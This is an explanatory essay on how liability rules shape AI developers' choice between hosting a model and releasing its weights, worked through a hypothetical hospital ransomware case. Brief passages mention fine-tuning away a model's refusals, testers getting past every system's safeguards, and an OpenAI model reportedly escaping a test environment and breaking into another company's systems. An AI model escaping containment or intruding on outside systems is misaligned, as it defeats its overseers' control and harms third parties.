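# How liability rules affect whether advanced AI is run as a service or released for download

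## What is the choice, and what are the liability rules?

A company that has trained an advanced AI model must decide whether to run it as a hosted service or let others download and run it. With a hosted service such as ChatGPT, the company keeps the model on its own computers, or on those of a cloud company it works with, and sells access through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model). To release a model for download, the company publishes its weights, the numbers that make up the model, as Meta has done with its Llama models and Alibaba with Qwen. Liability law, which determines who pays when someone suffers harm, bears on this decision because the same harm may cost the developer more under one arrangement than under the other, though people who study the subject disagree about which.

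Suppose a criminal wants to hold a hospital to ransom. He opens an account with an AI company and pays by card. Over a few weeks, he uses the company's model to find a security flaw in the hospital's remote-login software and to write code that exploits it. The code locks the patient records and shuts down the scanners. Surgeons cancel operations, and a patient dies in an ambulance on the way to another hospital.

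Now suppose that instead of opening an account, he downloads an equally capable model whose weights another company has published. He retrains it slightly so that it stops refusing requests for attack code, and runs the altered copy on rented machines. The attack and the death are the same. This story is invented but plausible. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes growing evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI tools in real cyberattacks.

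The hospital can sue the criminal whether he used the service or the download, but he is probably anonymous, abroad or broke. If he used the service, the other obvious defendant is the company that ran it, which took his money and could have seen every request he made. If he used the download, the other possible defendants are the company that published the weights, the website that stores them, the firm that rented out the machines and, if he used a copy that a hobbyist had altered, the hobbyist. It is quite possible that none of them saw any of the attack, and that the hospital never learns which model the criminal used.

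### From internal use to full release

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output, as y = 3x + 1 turns 2 into 7, but with a vast number of numbers, called weights, in place of the 3 and the 1. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan explains that developers start with more or less random weights, give the model the beginning of a sentence, compare its guess at the next word with the real one, adjust the weights slightly, and repeat. No one writes the weights by hand or can tell from reading them what the model will do.

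Fine-tuning is further training on a much smaller set of examples. Developers use it to improve a model's answers and to make it refuse certain requests, such as those for help with weapons. Anyone with the weights and modest skill can also use it to remove those refusals. Running a large model can be expensive. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of the graphics chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model at $200,000 or more. But users can rent such chips by the hour, and some smaller models run on a personal computer.

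A developer can choose from a range of arrangements between keeping a model secret and publishing it. In internal use, the developer runs the model for its own work, mostly AI research, without offering it to others. Internal use can still harm outsiders. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A hosted service lets outsiders send requests to the model and receive answers, but they cannot access the weights. Many services also let customers fine-tune a version of the model, which stays on the developer's machines and can be switched off by the developer.

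Vetted access gives different users different levels of access. The public might get a service with strict safeguards, while approved security firms get one with fewer or a trusted laboratory gets the weights. Ramakrishnan cites a report that OpenAI staff, with armed guards, carried a model's weights to Los Alamos National Laboratory in locked metal briefcases. A developer can also stage access over time. Anthropic gave one powerful model to the custodians of critical infrastructure first and released it more broadly later. Full release is the most open option, with the weights posted on the internet for anyone to download. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 study of released models, found no commonly adopted standard for when or how a developer should release a model fully. It proposes tiers, with a model becoming more open as its developer demonstrates that it is safe.

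The two choices differ in what the developer can still do once outsiders can use the model. The company whose service the criminal used could have made him prove his identity, run software that flags suspicious requests, limited how many he sent, and closed his account. It could also have watched for attempts to train the model out of refusing. After the attack, it could correct the model for every customer at once and give its logs to the police. The company that published its weights could test the model, train it to refuse, and leave dangerous material out of the training data before release. After release, it could do nothing about the copy on the criminal's machines. Researchers are trying to build safeguards that survive tampering, but Ramakrishnan says they have not yet succeeded.

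A developer also cannot undo a release. It can delete its own download page, but the copies people have already downloaded remain. A little fine-tuning, or extra software built around the model, can then bring out abilities that the developer's tests missed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary that argues for releasing the most capable models, concedes that it may be impossible to withdraw one whose dangers are discovered late. A developer that hosts its model, by contrast, can still release it later.

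Hosting still doesn't prevent all misuse, since testers at the UK's AI Security Institute have found a way past the safeguards of every system they have tried. Release also has benefits. Outside researchers can study a model's internals, which they generally can't do through an API, and a hospital could run a downloaded model on its patients' records without sending them to anybody. According to the commentary, there were about 140,000 altered versions of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen in August 2025. Each came from what lawyers call a downstream developer, a person or firm that builds on someone else's model, and presumably very few of these developers intended to demand a ransom.

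### What the hospital would have to prove

Negligence is liability for harm that someone causes by failing to take reasonable care, as when a driver reads a message at the wheel and hits a cyclist. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that legislatures don't have to extend negligence to AI, because everyone in the United States and other common-law countries already owes a general duty to take care not to injure people or damage their property. A claimant has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused them damage.

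Duty means the developer owed care to people in the claimant's position, and damage means a kind of loss the law compensates. The dead patient's family has a stronger claim on these points than a hospital that lost only money, because courts recognise a duty to protect others from purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. Breach means the developer did less than a reasonably careful developer would have done. To decide this, judges and juries consider industry standards, expert opinion, and whether the developer broke a safety statute.

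The claim is probably most likely to fail on causation. The family must show that the attack would not have succeeded without the model. They must also show that the criminal would not have got his code if the developer had taken the care it neglected, such as more testing or better monitoring. Courts sometimes relax this requirement when the carelessness is plain. The criminal's own act, which comes between the developer's carelessness and the harm, could also defeat the claim. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts now tend to let a defendant off because of a third person's crime only if the defendant could not have foreseen it, and AI companies have publicly acknowledged that their models could be used for this kind of crime. But some courts have shielded gun makers even from claims over foreseeable shootings, and a court could treat AI developers the same way.

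Under strict liability, a claimant does not have to prove breach but still has to prove causation. A person who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. Courts apply the rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a town, and are slow to add others. They also typically decline to apply it to the maker of a dangerous object once the object has left the maker's hands, which matters a good deal for published weights. A legislature could write a broader rule.

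Products liability covers defective products that a business sells or otherwise distributes commercially. Liability for manufacturing flaws is strict. If a bottle of lemonade bursts in a waitress's hand because the glass was flawed, she can recover from the bottler without proving that anyone at the plant was careless, which she could hardly find out. When the complaint is about the design of the whole product line or a missing warning, many courts weigh risks against benefits, which is close to a negligence test. Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product.

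Vicarious liability makes one party pay for a wrong that another committed on its behalf. If a courier runs a red light while making deliveries, the delivery firm pays for the harm, even if its managers did nothing wrong. Some scholars would treat an AI model like the courier and its developer or user like the firm. Ramakrishnan objects that the analogy fails once the model is released for download, because a model running on a stranger's computer no longer acts for its developer, just as a former trainee no longer acts for the charity that trained him.

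Enterprise liability, as the term is used here, goes furthest. It makes a business bear the typical accident costs of its whole activity, without proof of fault or defect. Workers' compensation is a familiar example. A warehouse worker who falls off a ladder is paid through a scheme that employers fund, and nobody has to show that the ladder was faulty or the foreman careless. A judge gave the rationale in *Powell v. Fall*, an 1880 English case about damage from a dangerous machine. He reasoned that if the machine's earnings could not cover the harm it did, its use was "mischievous to the public and ought to be suppressed". Under such a rule, an AI developer would pay for the typical harms of offering models, including those that no reasonable precaution would have prevented. Lawmakers would still have to decide which harms belong to the developer's business and which to its customers' businesses.

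All of these liability rules apply after somebody has been hurt, whereas regulation can apply beforehand. A fire inspector can close a restaurant kitchen that has never burned, but a neighbour has to wait for a fire before suing. An AI regulator could likewise require tests or a licence before a developer offers a model in any form, and fine developers that skip them. In court, breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence, while following it helps the developer's defence but does not normally clear the developer of negligence. The United States does not yet have much of this regulation, so for most purposes only liability applies, though California and New York require developers of the most advanced models to adopt safety protocols and report incidents.

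### Two opposite expectations

Commentators usually expect stricter liability to favour hosting. A developer that runs its own model may avoid lawsuits by closing accounts and correcting flaws, whereas one that has published its weights would be liable for the actions of users it can't monitor or stop. In a December 2023 brief on open models, Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) warned that liability for downstream harm was likely to hurt their developers disproportionately. AI Frontiers makes the same case at more length, arguing that developers with custody of their models can cope with uncertain liability rules, while those without it work in an "inherently unfavorable legal environment". This reasoning from incentives is reasonable as far as it goes, but the commentators do not name a developer that withheld its weights for fear of being sued.

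The opposite expectation is that keeping control of a model exposes the developer to more liability. A court can blame a developer who was able to watch and intervene but didn't, and the service logs that help the police also help the family's lawyers. Ramakrishnan considers a cyberattack much like the one on the hospital and notes that victims will find it harder to prove which model the attacker used if he downloaded it than if he went through an API. The need to prove causation therefore gives the developer a reason to choose the more dangerous form of release. Negligence also gives the developer a reason not to publish the weights, because doing so without good reason may itself count as careless. Strict liability removes that reason, because care makes no difference to the outcome. If this is right, strict liability rewards release more than negligence does, which is the reverse of the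 usual expectation.

Developers may also believe that giving a model away protects them from liability, and this belief can affect their release decisions even if it is mistaken. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI* (2026), Choi describes a tacit assumption that the label "open source" brings immunity from liability, and traces it to a discredited doctrine that once protected charities from lawsuits. Choi argues that liability should not depend on openness at all.

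Much of the disagreement depends on traceability, meaning the chance that someone can prove a harm came from a particular developer's model. Lawyers writing about AI tend to discuss this under causation. If the police seize the criminal's machines and find the altered weights on them, the family has a claim against the company that published the originals, and the company can't point to any monitoring in its defence. If the police have only a ransom note, the family can sue only the criminal.

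## How does a liability rule enter the release decision?

A developer choosing between hosting a model and releasing it will probably compare the profit it expects from each, after subtracting what it expects to pay in damages. Strict liability gives the simplest sum, because a court doesn't have to judge how the developer behaved. Let p be the chance that offering the model in a given way leads to a disaster such as the attack on the hospital, t the traceability of the disaster, D the damage in dollars and A the developer's assets. The expected liability is

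p × t × min(D, A)

where min(D, A) is whichever of the two is smaller, since a company can't pay more than it has.

Under a negligence rule, expected liability is p × t × n × min(D, A), where n is the chance that a court finds the developer careless for hosting or releasing the model. The developer has to estimate p, t and n separately for hosting and for release. A court might find a developer careless for publishing the weights of a model it knew was good at breaking into hospital computer systems, or for hosting such a model and ignoring a customer's obvious misuse.

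Under enterprise liability, n again drops out of the calculation, and the developer adds up p × t × min(D, A) for every harm typical of its business. Those harms might include everyday fraud and bad medical advice as well as rare disasters.

The formula leaves out legal fees, insurance and reputation. Reputation may matter a good deal. Ramakrishnan cites empirical studies in which the risk of bad publicity from a lawsuit deterred companies more than the damages did. Negligence suits probably generate more of that publicity, because the claimants have to uncover what the company knew and did.

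### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer with $50 billion in assets has a model that could help someone carry out an attack that does $10 billion in damage. Releasing the weights instead of hosting the model raises the chance of the attack from 0.1% to 0.4%, because nobody can watch the users or cut them off. It also lowers the chance that the victims can trace the attack from 90% to 20%, and raises the chance that a court would call the developer's decision careless from 20% to 60%.

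Under strict liability, hosting costs 0.1% × 0.9 × $10 billion, or $9 million. The other figures follow in the same way.

| Rule (invented figures) | Hosting | Release | Cheaper for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $9m | $8m | Release |
| Negligence | $1.8m | $4.8m | Hosting |
| Strict liability, if victims can trace 90% of attacks either way | $9m | $36m | Hosting |

Releasing a model is four times as likely to end in disaster as hosting it, yet under strict liability the developer can expect to pay $1 million less in damages if it releases. This is because victims are 4.5 times as likely to trace an attack to the developer when the model is hosted. If they could trace 22.5% of attacks using released weights, instead of 20%, expected damages would be equal. Under negligence, a court is also three times as likely to find the developer at fault for releasing, so release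 is cheaper only if attacks using hosted models are more than twelve times as likely to be traced.

Enterprise liability could push developers further towards release. Suppose everyday frauds and accidents do $30 million of harm whether the model is hosted or released, and victims can trace them as often as they can trace the big attack. The developer's bill rises by $27 million if it hosts the model but only $6 million if it releases it. An industry-wide compensation fund could avoid this because victims wouldn't have to identify the model, but someone would have to estimate how dangerous each mode is to set developers' charges. Separately, Geistfeld (2026) argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict enterprise liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by raising the cost of insuring against injury.

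Nobody seems to have measured t for either mode, but there are reasons to think it is higher for hosting. *Acting with AI* (2026) proposes a way to divide fault between users and developers, with the log of their interaction as the main evidence. A hosted service can keep such a log, whereas downloaded copies spread out of the developer's sight (*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, 2026). The size of the difference will vary with the harm. A criminal who used a stolen account on a hosted service might also be hard to trace, and a hospital that openly ran a downloaded model on its patients' records would know who developed it.

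### Rewarding the choice that is harder to trace

Ramakrishnan derives the traceability problem from a more general problem with evidence. The prospect of lawsuits gives companies a reason not to test their products for dangers, as has happened with toxic chemicals. If a company tests its product and finds a danger, its records can help a claimant prove that the product caused the injury and that the company knew of the risk. Proof that the company knew can bring punitive damages on top of compensation. Evidence of causation is especially harmful to a company under strict liability, because a claimant who has it needs to prove little else.

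Publishing the weights also leaves less evidence of causation, without the developer having to destroy or hide anything, because the logs never exist. This lowers t in the formula, which favors release under both rules. But Ramakrishnan argues that under negligence, releasing without a good reason also raises n. He sees no such offsetting effect under strict liability, where n does not apply.

Strict liability rewards release only if release reduces traceability by a larger factor than it raises p, the probability of a disaster. If traceability stayed the same, a developer that made a disaster four times as likely would also quadruple its expected bill. In the example, traceability falls by slightly more than a factor of four, but the numbers were chosen to show that strict liability can reward release. If victims could trace half of the attacks that used released weights, strict liability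 would cost the developer $20 million for release and $9 million for hosting.

Negligence is not guaranteed to offset release's advantage either. A court might find more fault with a developer that hosted its model and ignored the logs than with one that tested its model carefully and published it for good reasons. Ramakrishnan expects that once many models can carry out cyberattacks, releasing another will often be justified, because it may help defenders more than attackers. If the chance of a finding of carelessness were 60% for hosting and 20% for release, negligence would cost $5.4 million for hosting and $1.6 million for release, a bigger advantage for release than under strict liability. Choi argues that giving code away doesn't excuse a developer from taking due care. If courts accept this, the chance of such a finding would stay above zero for release, but the argument wouldn't make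 it high.

### More lenient courts and better forensics

Courts sometimes relax the requirement to prove causation, which could reduce the advantage a developer gains when harm is hard to trace back to it. Ramakrishnan gives several examples. A claimant who says that a company should have warned of a danger can rarely prove that they would have heeded the warning, so some courts presume it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Judge Guido Calabresi ruled that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers*, a sailor went overboard, and the captain chose not to turn back because nobody had seen the man for more than five hours. The court made the defendant pay full damages even though no one could show that a search would have saved him.

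These cases would help the dead patient's family if they knew which developer to sue. The people suing over the lost sailor knew whose ship it was and were unsure only whether the captain's decision had made a difference. A family with only a ransom note doesn't know whose model wrote the attack code, and can't find out from a presumption about what careful testing would have achieved.

Litigation over DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women, is a closer parallel for victims who can't tell which AI model was used to harm them. Many of the injured daughters couldn't find out whose pills their mothers had taken, and courts let them recover damages from the manufacturers in proportion to their market shares. This would be harder with AI models. The pills were essentially the same, but one model may be far better than another at finding a security flaw, so a court would have to decide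 which models could have found the flaw in question.

Leniency towards victims may also depend on the liability rule, since judges tend to show it when the carelessness is plain. Claimants don't need to present evidence of carelessness in a strict liability case, and Ramakrishnan speculates that judges might then be more demanding about causation. If so, t is higher under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose leniency towards victims of a plainly careless release raised t from 0.2 to 0.5, but only in negligence cases. The developer's cost of release under negligence would then rise from $4.8 million to $12 million, exceeding the $8 million it would still face under strict liability.

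Forensic methods could raise t under both rules. A developer might build a watermark into its model, a hidden pattern in the output that identifies its source, or investigators might learn to recognise a model by its coding style. In the example, traceability for released weights only has to exceed 22.5% for strict liability to favour hosting. But a criminal who has the weights can try to train out the watermark, as he trained out the refusals.

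The developer would also have to be willing to add the watermark, and liability gives it a reason not to. If a watermark raised the traceability of released weights from 20% to 90%, it would add $28 million to the developer's expected bill under strict liability and $16.8 million under negligence. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that strict liability makes evidence of causation more costly to the company. Under negligence, though, leaving out a cheap and reliable watermark might itself count as careless. A hosting developer has a similar reason to keep fewer logs. Chan (2026) calls this behaviour "algorithmic defensive design" and studies it in *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, using a formal model in which developers of medical AI can design both the system's recommendations and the record on which their later liability depends. A developer that does this is choosing its own t, so a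 legislature that wanted strict liability to favour hosting would probably need to set rules for logs and watermarks too.

### Is releasing a model a question of care?

Ramakrishnan, in arguing for negligence, assumes that a court will ask whether it was careless to release the model at all. The law professor Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, expects courts to ask a narrower question. Their disagreement depends on a distinction Ramakrishnan takes from the economist Steven Shavell, between a person's level of care and their level of activity. Level of care is how carefully they do something, and level of activity is how much of it they do, or whether they do it at all. In the standard economic account, negligence makes people take the right amount of care but doesn't stop them from doing too much of a dangerous thing.

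Ramakrishnan illustrates this with a truck driver who takes a long route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles put pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find the driver negligent on the ground that the view wasn't worth the risk. If driving were subject to strict liability, he would have to compensate anyone he hit, so he would take the long route only if the view was worth more to him than the added risk to others.

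Weil expects courts in AI negligence cases to ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, not whether it should have built such a system at all, given how little anyone knows about making one safe. Similarly, when an SUV driver runs over a pedestrian, a court will ask whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, not whether the trip was worth making or whether a lighter car would have done. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil adds that some harmful behaviour may emerge that current science can neither predict nor prevent. In that case there is no precaution the developer should have taken, so "negligence doctrine has no purchase". Weil would use strict liability instead, and in *Your AI Breaks It?* compares developing the most advanced models to blasting with dynamite.

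If Weil is right about the courts, n depends only on testing and similar precautions, which the developer can take whether it chooses hosting or release, so the choice itself doesn't affect n. If n is 30% for both, negligence costs the developer $2.7 million for hosting and $2.4 million for release. Release is again cheaper, by the same proportion as under strict liability, so the offsetting effect that Ramakrishnan relies on disappears.

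Weil's remedy also has trouble with released weights. He writes that defendants bear the full social costs of their actions under strict liability, but they bear only the costs that someone traces to them. In the example, the expected harm is $10 million from hosting and $40 million from release. Under strict liability, the developer would pay 90% of that harm ($9 million) if it hosts and 20% ($8 million) if it releases.

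Ramakrishnan answers Weil on several grounds. Releasing a risky model can count either as too much activity or as too little care in the business of releasing models, and Ramakrishnan finds the second description more natural. Courts have also said that some things shouldn't be done at all. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In *Bolton v. Stone*, a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid remarked that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there.

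Juries, too, hear only a broad instruction about what a reasonably careful person would do, which doesn't distinguish between care and activity. Ramakrishnan has found no AI company that has argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. Companies instead say they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did when the parents of a teenager who had killed himself sued it. He thinks a company that told a jury it had released a dangerous system without knowing how to control it would risk punitive damages.

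These are good reasons to think negligence law may matter, but they don't settle how a court would treat published weights. Few developers will release a model that is too harmful for anyone to use. The woman in the cricket case lost because the risk of being hit was so small. The lawsuits Ramakrishnan cites are mostly about hosted chatbots. He concedes that judges sometimes dismiss such claims before a jury hears them, because they defer to social norms or other branches of government, or doubt their competence to decide.

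Still, a court can probably judge the choice between hosting and release more easily than the choices Weil has in mind. To decide whether a company should have built an advanced model at all, a court would have to weigh all the good and bad that might come of it. Deciding whether the company should have kept the model behind an API seems more like asking whether a driver was speeding than whether the trip was worth making. The court can compare two ways of offering the same model, one of which would have let the company close the criminal's account.

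Weil's point has more force when the developer is also considering keeping the model off the market. Suppose that hosting and release would each earn $5 million before liability. Under strict liability the developer would lose money either way, so it would do neither. Under negligence it would make $3.2 million by hosting. Whether strict liability gives the better result here depends on how much the model would have benefited other people. The expected harm from hosting is $10 million, more than the developer earns, but researchers, patients and network defenders might gain much more than $10 million without paying the developer for it. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for AI is that it charges the developer for harm to outsiders but gives no credit for benefits to them, whereas a court deciding a negligence case can take those benefits into account.

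### Revenue and the formal models of openness

Liability is often a small part of the decision. Suppose hosting would earn the developer $200 million more than release because customers pay for each request. No rule in the table would then lead it to release the model, since releasing would save it at most $1 million in liability. Suppose instead that release is worth $100 million more because a free model brings customers to the company's other products. Even strict liability with equal traceability would reduce that advantage by only $27 million. The rule matters when the two modes are about equally profitable or the danger is much greater. If the chance of disaster were ten times higher in both modes, the $27 million would become $270 million, and the developer would host.

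Most formal models of openness are about this commercial side. In *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), a developer chooses how open to make a model, on a scale from 0 to 1. A specialist firm then fine-tunes it, and the two divide the revenue. Openness reduces the developer's fees, but it also lowers running costs and earns some reputation. Without regulation, developers tend to keep stronger models closed, because those earn enough without the specialist's improvements. A regulator can set a minimum level of openness and a penalty for falling short of it, though a developer with a strong model may choose to pay the penalty. The penalty falls on closed models, and the paper does not include an injured third party who could sue over an open one.

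*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a competitor who arrives later. Opening a model makes it easier for a customer to build on, but also makes it easier for the customer to switch to the competitor. The customer also learns to work with the model it already uses, which discourages switching. Under certain conditions, the most profitable level of openness falls and then rises as this learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, the developer opens the model fully and charges a high fee while it can. When learning is stronger, it restricts openness to keep the customer. When learning is stronger still, it can cut the fee and open up again, because the customer is likely to stay. The analysis includes only the two developers, a firm that builds on their models and that firm's users, so it again leaves out harm to people outside the market.

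*Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) models release as a decision the firm faces in each period. The firm compares the value of an irreversible release with the profit from its API plus the value of being able to release later. The formula at the start of this section leaves out the option to wait. It therefore probably understates the appeal of hosting to a developer that is unsure how courts will rule, because the developer can host now and release once the law is clearer.

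Models of security do include harm to outsiders. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, defines a private lab's payoff as its profit minus the share of the harm that it bears. If the lab has enough assets, that share would be t under strict liability and t × n under negligence. But Commey uses the same share for every way of releasing the model, which rules out the difference in traceability that Ramakrishnan's argument depends on. Commey then sets aside the lab's choice and analyzes which policy would be best for society.

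Commey's answer depends partly on who could get a similar capability anyway. Withholding a model does little to slow a state agency that can steal or buy a substitute, and it may hold back a small hospital that can't. Commey compares four policies: controlled access, early access for defenders followed by release, release with safeguards, and release with few restrictions. Release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of 2,048 combinations of assumptions and controlled access in 18.3%, though these shares are not probabilities. When Commey widened the range of assumptions, controlled access rose to 32.3%, almost level with release with safeguards. Even so, the comparison shows that a rule based only on harm would leave out the help that release gives defenders, which outweighs the added misuse in many of the combinations.

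*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz et al., 2026) models a lab that decides how long defenders should have a new model before attackers get it. A head start helps the defenders. Giving the model to both groups at once leaves the defenders no better off, because they still have to test and install their repairs while an attacker needs only one working exploit. The lab in this model weighs the defenders' welfare against the drawbacks of delay, so it behaves as if it bore their losses. A real lab might need a liability rule to make it take those losses into account.

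In *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans comes closest to modeling liability and release together. In his model, a bank and an attacker both search the bank's software for flaws, and policy sets the bank's head start and the liability for harm. Depending on the circumstances, the best combination of the two involves withholding the AI model, staging access to it or releasing it at once. Full liability isn't always best, because an attacker who expects the bank to repair its flaws quickly will hurry. Liability here makes the bank defend itself harder, but it doesn't give the developer a reason to prefer one release mode to another.

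Chen and Hua, in *The Economic Journal*, model liability for AI products that could do more damage than anyone could pay for. They study how much autonomy a product is given and how much research goes into its safety, but there seems to be no published model of how strict liability and negligence would each affect a developer's choice between hosting and releasing weights.

Such a model would also have to specify whose estimate of p it uses. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society, and that a regulator can't observe what they believe. They find that taxes based on expected or actual harm fail to produce the right amount of testing and release, and propose that a regulator approve each system in two stages instead. Liability has the same weakness, because a developer bases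 its decision on the damages it expects to pay. In the example with equal traceability, strict liability favours hosting by $27 million. But a developer that wrongly believed release was no more dangerous than hosting would expect to pay $9 million either way, so the rule would give it no reason to host.

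## When is a developer liable for released weights?

Victims who trace an attack to the developer of published weights may well be unable to make the developer pay, although the strict liability formula assumes they can. Suppose the police seize the criminal's machines, find the altered model and identify the company that published the original. The dead patient's family can then sue a defendant with money, but the company can reply that it gave the weights away and sold nothing, that a stranger altered them and used them to commit a crime, and that anyone who downloaded them agreed not to hold the company responsible.

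No American court appears to have decided an injury claim against a developer over weights it published for download, so lawyers have to reason from cases about factory machines, ships' valves and anthrax.

### Is a free download a product?

The family would probably want to sue under products liability, where they may not have to prove that the company was careless. In California, a claimant alleging a dangerous design can win by proving that the defendant made, distributed or sold the product and that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, unless the defendant proves that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

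Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan cites a Missouri appeals court that treated Lyft's ride-hailing app as a product in 2025, and a California trial court that declined to treat social media platforms as products in 2023 but let negligence claims against them proceed. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the first major injury suit over a modern chatbot, a federal judge in Florida ruled before trial that the chatbot was a product, although the company ran it as a service rather than releasing it for download.

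A company that gives its weights away faces products liability only if it distributes them commercially. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors whose summaries of the law many courts follow, treats a business as a commercial distributor if it gives away a product to promote that product or some other commercial activity. A shampoo company that delivers free samples to homes is one example.

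Ramakrishnan imagines a teenager who downloads a model from an online repository and chats with it until it induces him to harm himself. The developer had not adequately tested the model for this tendency. Products liability arguably applies if the developer published the model for commercial advantage, but almost certainly does not if it had no such motive. A company that rents out computing power, for example, may profit when good models are free, because people then buy more computing power to run them. The technology industry calls this strategy commoditizing the complement.

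So a university laboratory would have a better defence than a large technology company, even if their models were equally dangerous. A court could avoid this result by treating every release as a distribution, but Ramakrishnan points out that hobbyists would then be liable too, because products liability extends to everyone in the chain of distribution, from manufacturer to retailer. If a hobbyist built a downloaded model into a free app and the model told a plainly suicidal user where to find tall buildings nearby, the hobbyist would be liable for a flaw he did not create.

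Courts could exempt a hobbyist from strict liability. In *Loomis v. Amazon* (2021), a California court listed reasons for holding a distributor strictly liable: it can help make the product safe, it can spread the cost of compensation along the chain, and it may be the only member the victim can reach. A hobbyist can do little to improve safety or spread the cost, though he may be the only person the victim can find. Ramakrishnan worries that each exception would make the law less predictable.

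A design claim also fits poorly if the family's real complaint is that the company should have kept the model behind an API. In a design case, the jury compares the product with a safer design, but the family may not object to the design. Ramakrishnan makes a similar point about a developer that carelessly gives a useful but dangerous model to an untrustworthy firm. The developer's mistake was handing over the model, which may be as well designed as anyone could make it.

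Negligence has none of these limits. The general duty to take reasonable care applies whether or not a developer charges for its model, and it can cover weights that the developer never meant to publish. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), Florida's highest court recognised that an organisation holding anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. If a developer must take care to secure dangerous weights, it should presumably also have to take care in deciding whether to release them. However, judges can make exceptions to the duty on policy grounds, and a developer would ask for one because a criminal did the harm.

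### When somebody else commits the crime

Judges have made such exceptions for other businesses. A car dealer can foresee that some customers will drive badly, but courts have ruled that dealers have no duty to check that their customers have a driving licence. The American Law Institute explains that selling cars is an ordinary, socially accepted activity, and that sending every claim that a dealer sold to the wrong customer to a jury would be troublesome. An AI company could make the same argument about publishing a general-purpose model, particularly as it has even less chance than a car dealer to vet the people who download it.

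Ramakrishnan argues against strict liability with the example of a model that teaches programming so well that a complete beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money in it. He finds it highly implausible that the developer should have to pay simply because releasing the model made the theft possible, and he thinks virtually all courts would agree. Under negligence, a judge could dismiss the claim because teaching people to program is not careless, or because the developer owed the wallet's owner no duty. The owner would also struggle to recover because he lost only money. Musser (2025), in *Software Torts and Software Contracts*, notes that tort law does not generally make developers pay for economic injuries from bad code.

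The hospital's case is stronger than the wallet owner's if the company knew more about what its model could do. Under another of the Institute's rules, someone else's crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because that crime was likely. For example, a hotel clerk who hands a guest's room key to a stranger is still to blame if the stranger burgles the room. A developer whose own tests had shown that its model could break into hospital networks would be closer to the clerk than to the developer of the programming tutor, who knew only that some pupils are dishonest.

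A developer would struggle to argue that criminal misuse of released weights is unforeseeable, because it has already happened. *Untangling AI Openness*, by Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, describes WormGPT, a tool that criminals built on the open model GPT-J and used to write malware and convincing phishing emails. But foreseeability may not be enough to establish a duty. Car dealers can foresee that some buyers will drive badly, yet they generally have no duty to prevent it.

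These rulings on duty could remove the restraint that Ramakrishnan expects from negligence. If courts decided that publishers of weights owe strangers no duty, n in the earlier formula would be zero for release. If they also decided that a company hosting a model does owe a duty, because it can see what its customers are doing, negligence would favour release however much more dangerous release was. Ramakrishnan accepts that courts may often need to limit or tailor the duty, partly because developers would struggle to insure against every misuse of a general-purpose model. But he calls it indefensible to hold that developers should owe no duty at all for foreseeable misuse.

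### When somebody else alters the model

The criminal also retrained the model to stop refusing. Courts have dealt with similar alterations to factory machines. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a company bought a plastic-moulding machine with a gate that kept the operator's hands away from the moulds, then cut a hole in the gate to suit its work. A teenage employee reached through the hole and injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable, in negligence or under strict liability, because its customer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. This was so even though the manufacturer might have foreseen the change.

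The same court softened this in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a case about a meat grinder whose owner had removed the safety guard. It held that a manufacturer may still be liable for failing to warn of the danger of using a machine without its guard. That would not help the hospital, because a warning would not have stopped a criminal who wanted the refusals gone. Many other states ask whether the manufacturer could have foreseen the alteration. The company is in a weaker position under that test, because AI developers know that a little fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals. The family could also argue that the model was already unsafe when it was released, because its refusals were so easy to remove.

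Alterations can be careless as well as malicious. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer gives a university a copy of its newest weights under a commercial agreement. The university fine-tunes them to diagnose rare diseases but does it badly, and a patient receives the wrong diagnosis. Ramakrishnan thinks it may be right to hold the university liable, but not the developer, unless the developer had some reason to suspect that the university would be careless. Otherwise, developers might stop supplying models for valuable work. In this example, though, the developer chose its partner. If it had posted the weights for anyone to download, it could not have known who would fine-tune them or how competently.

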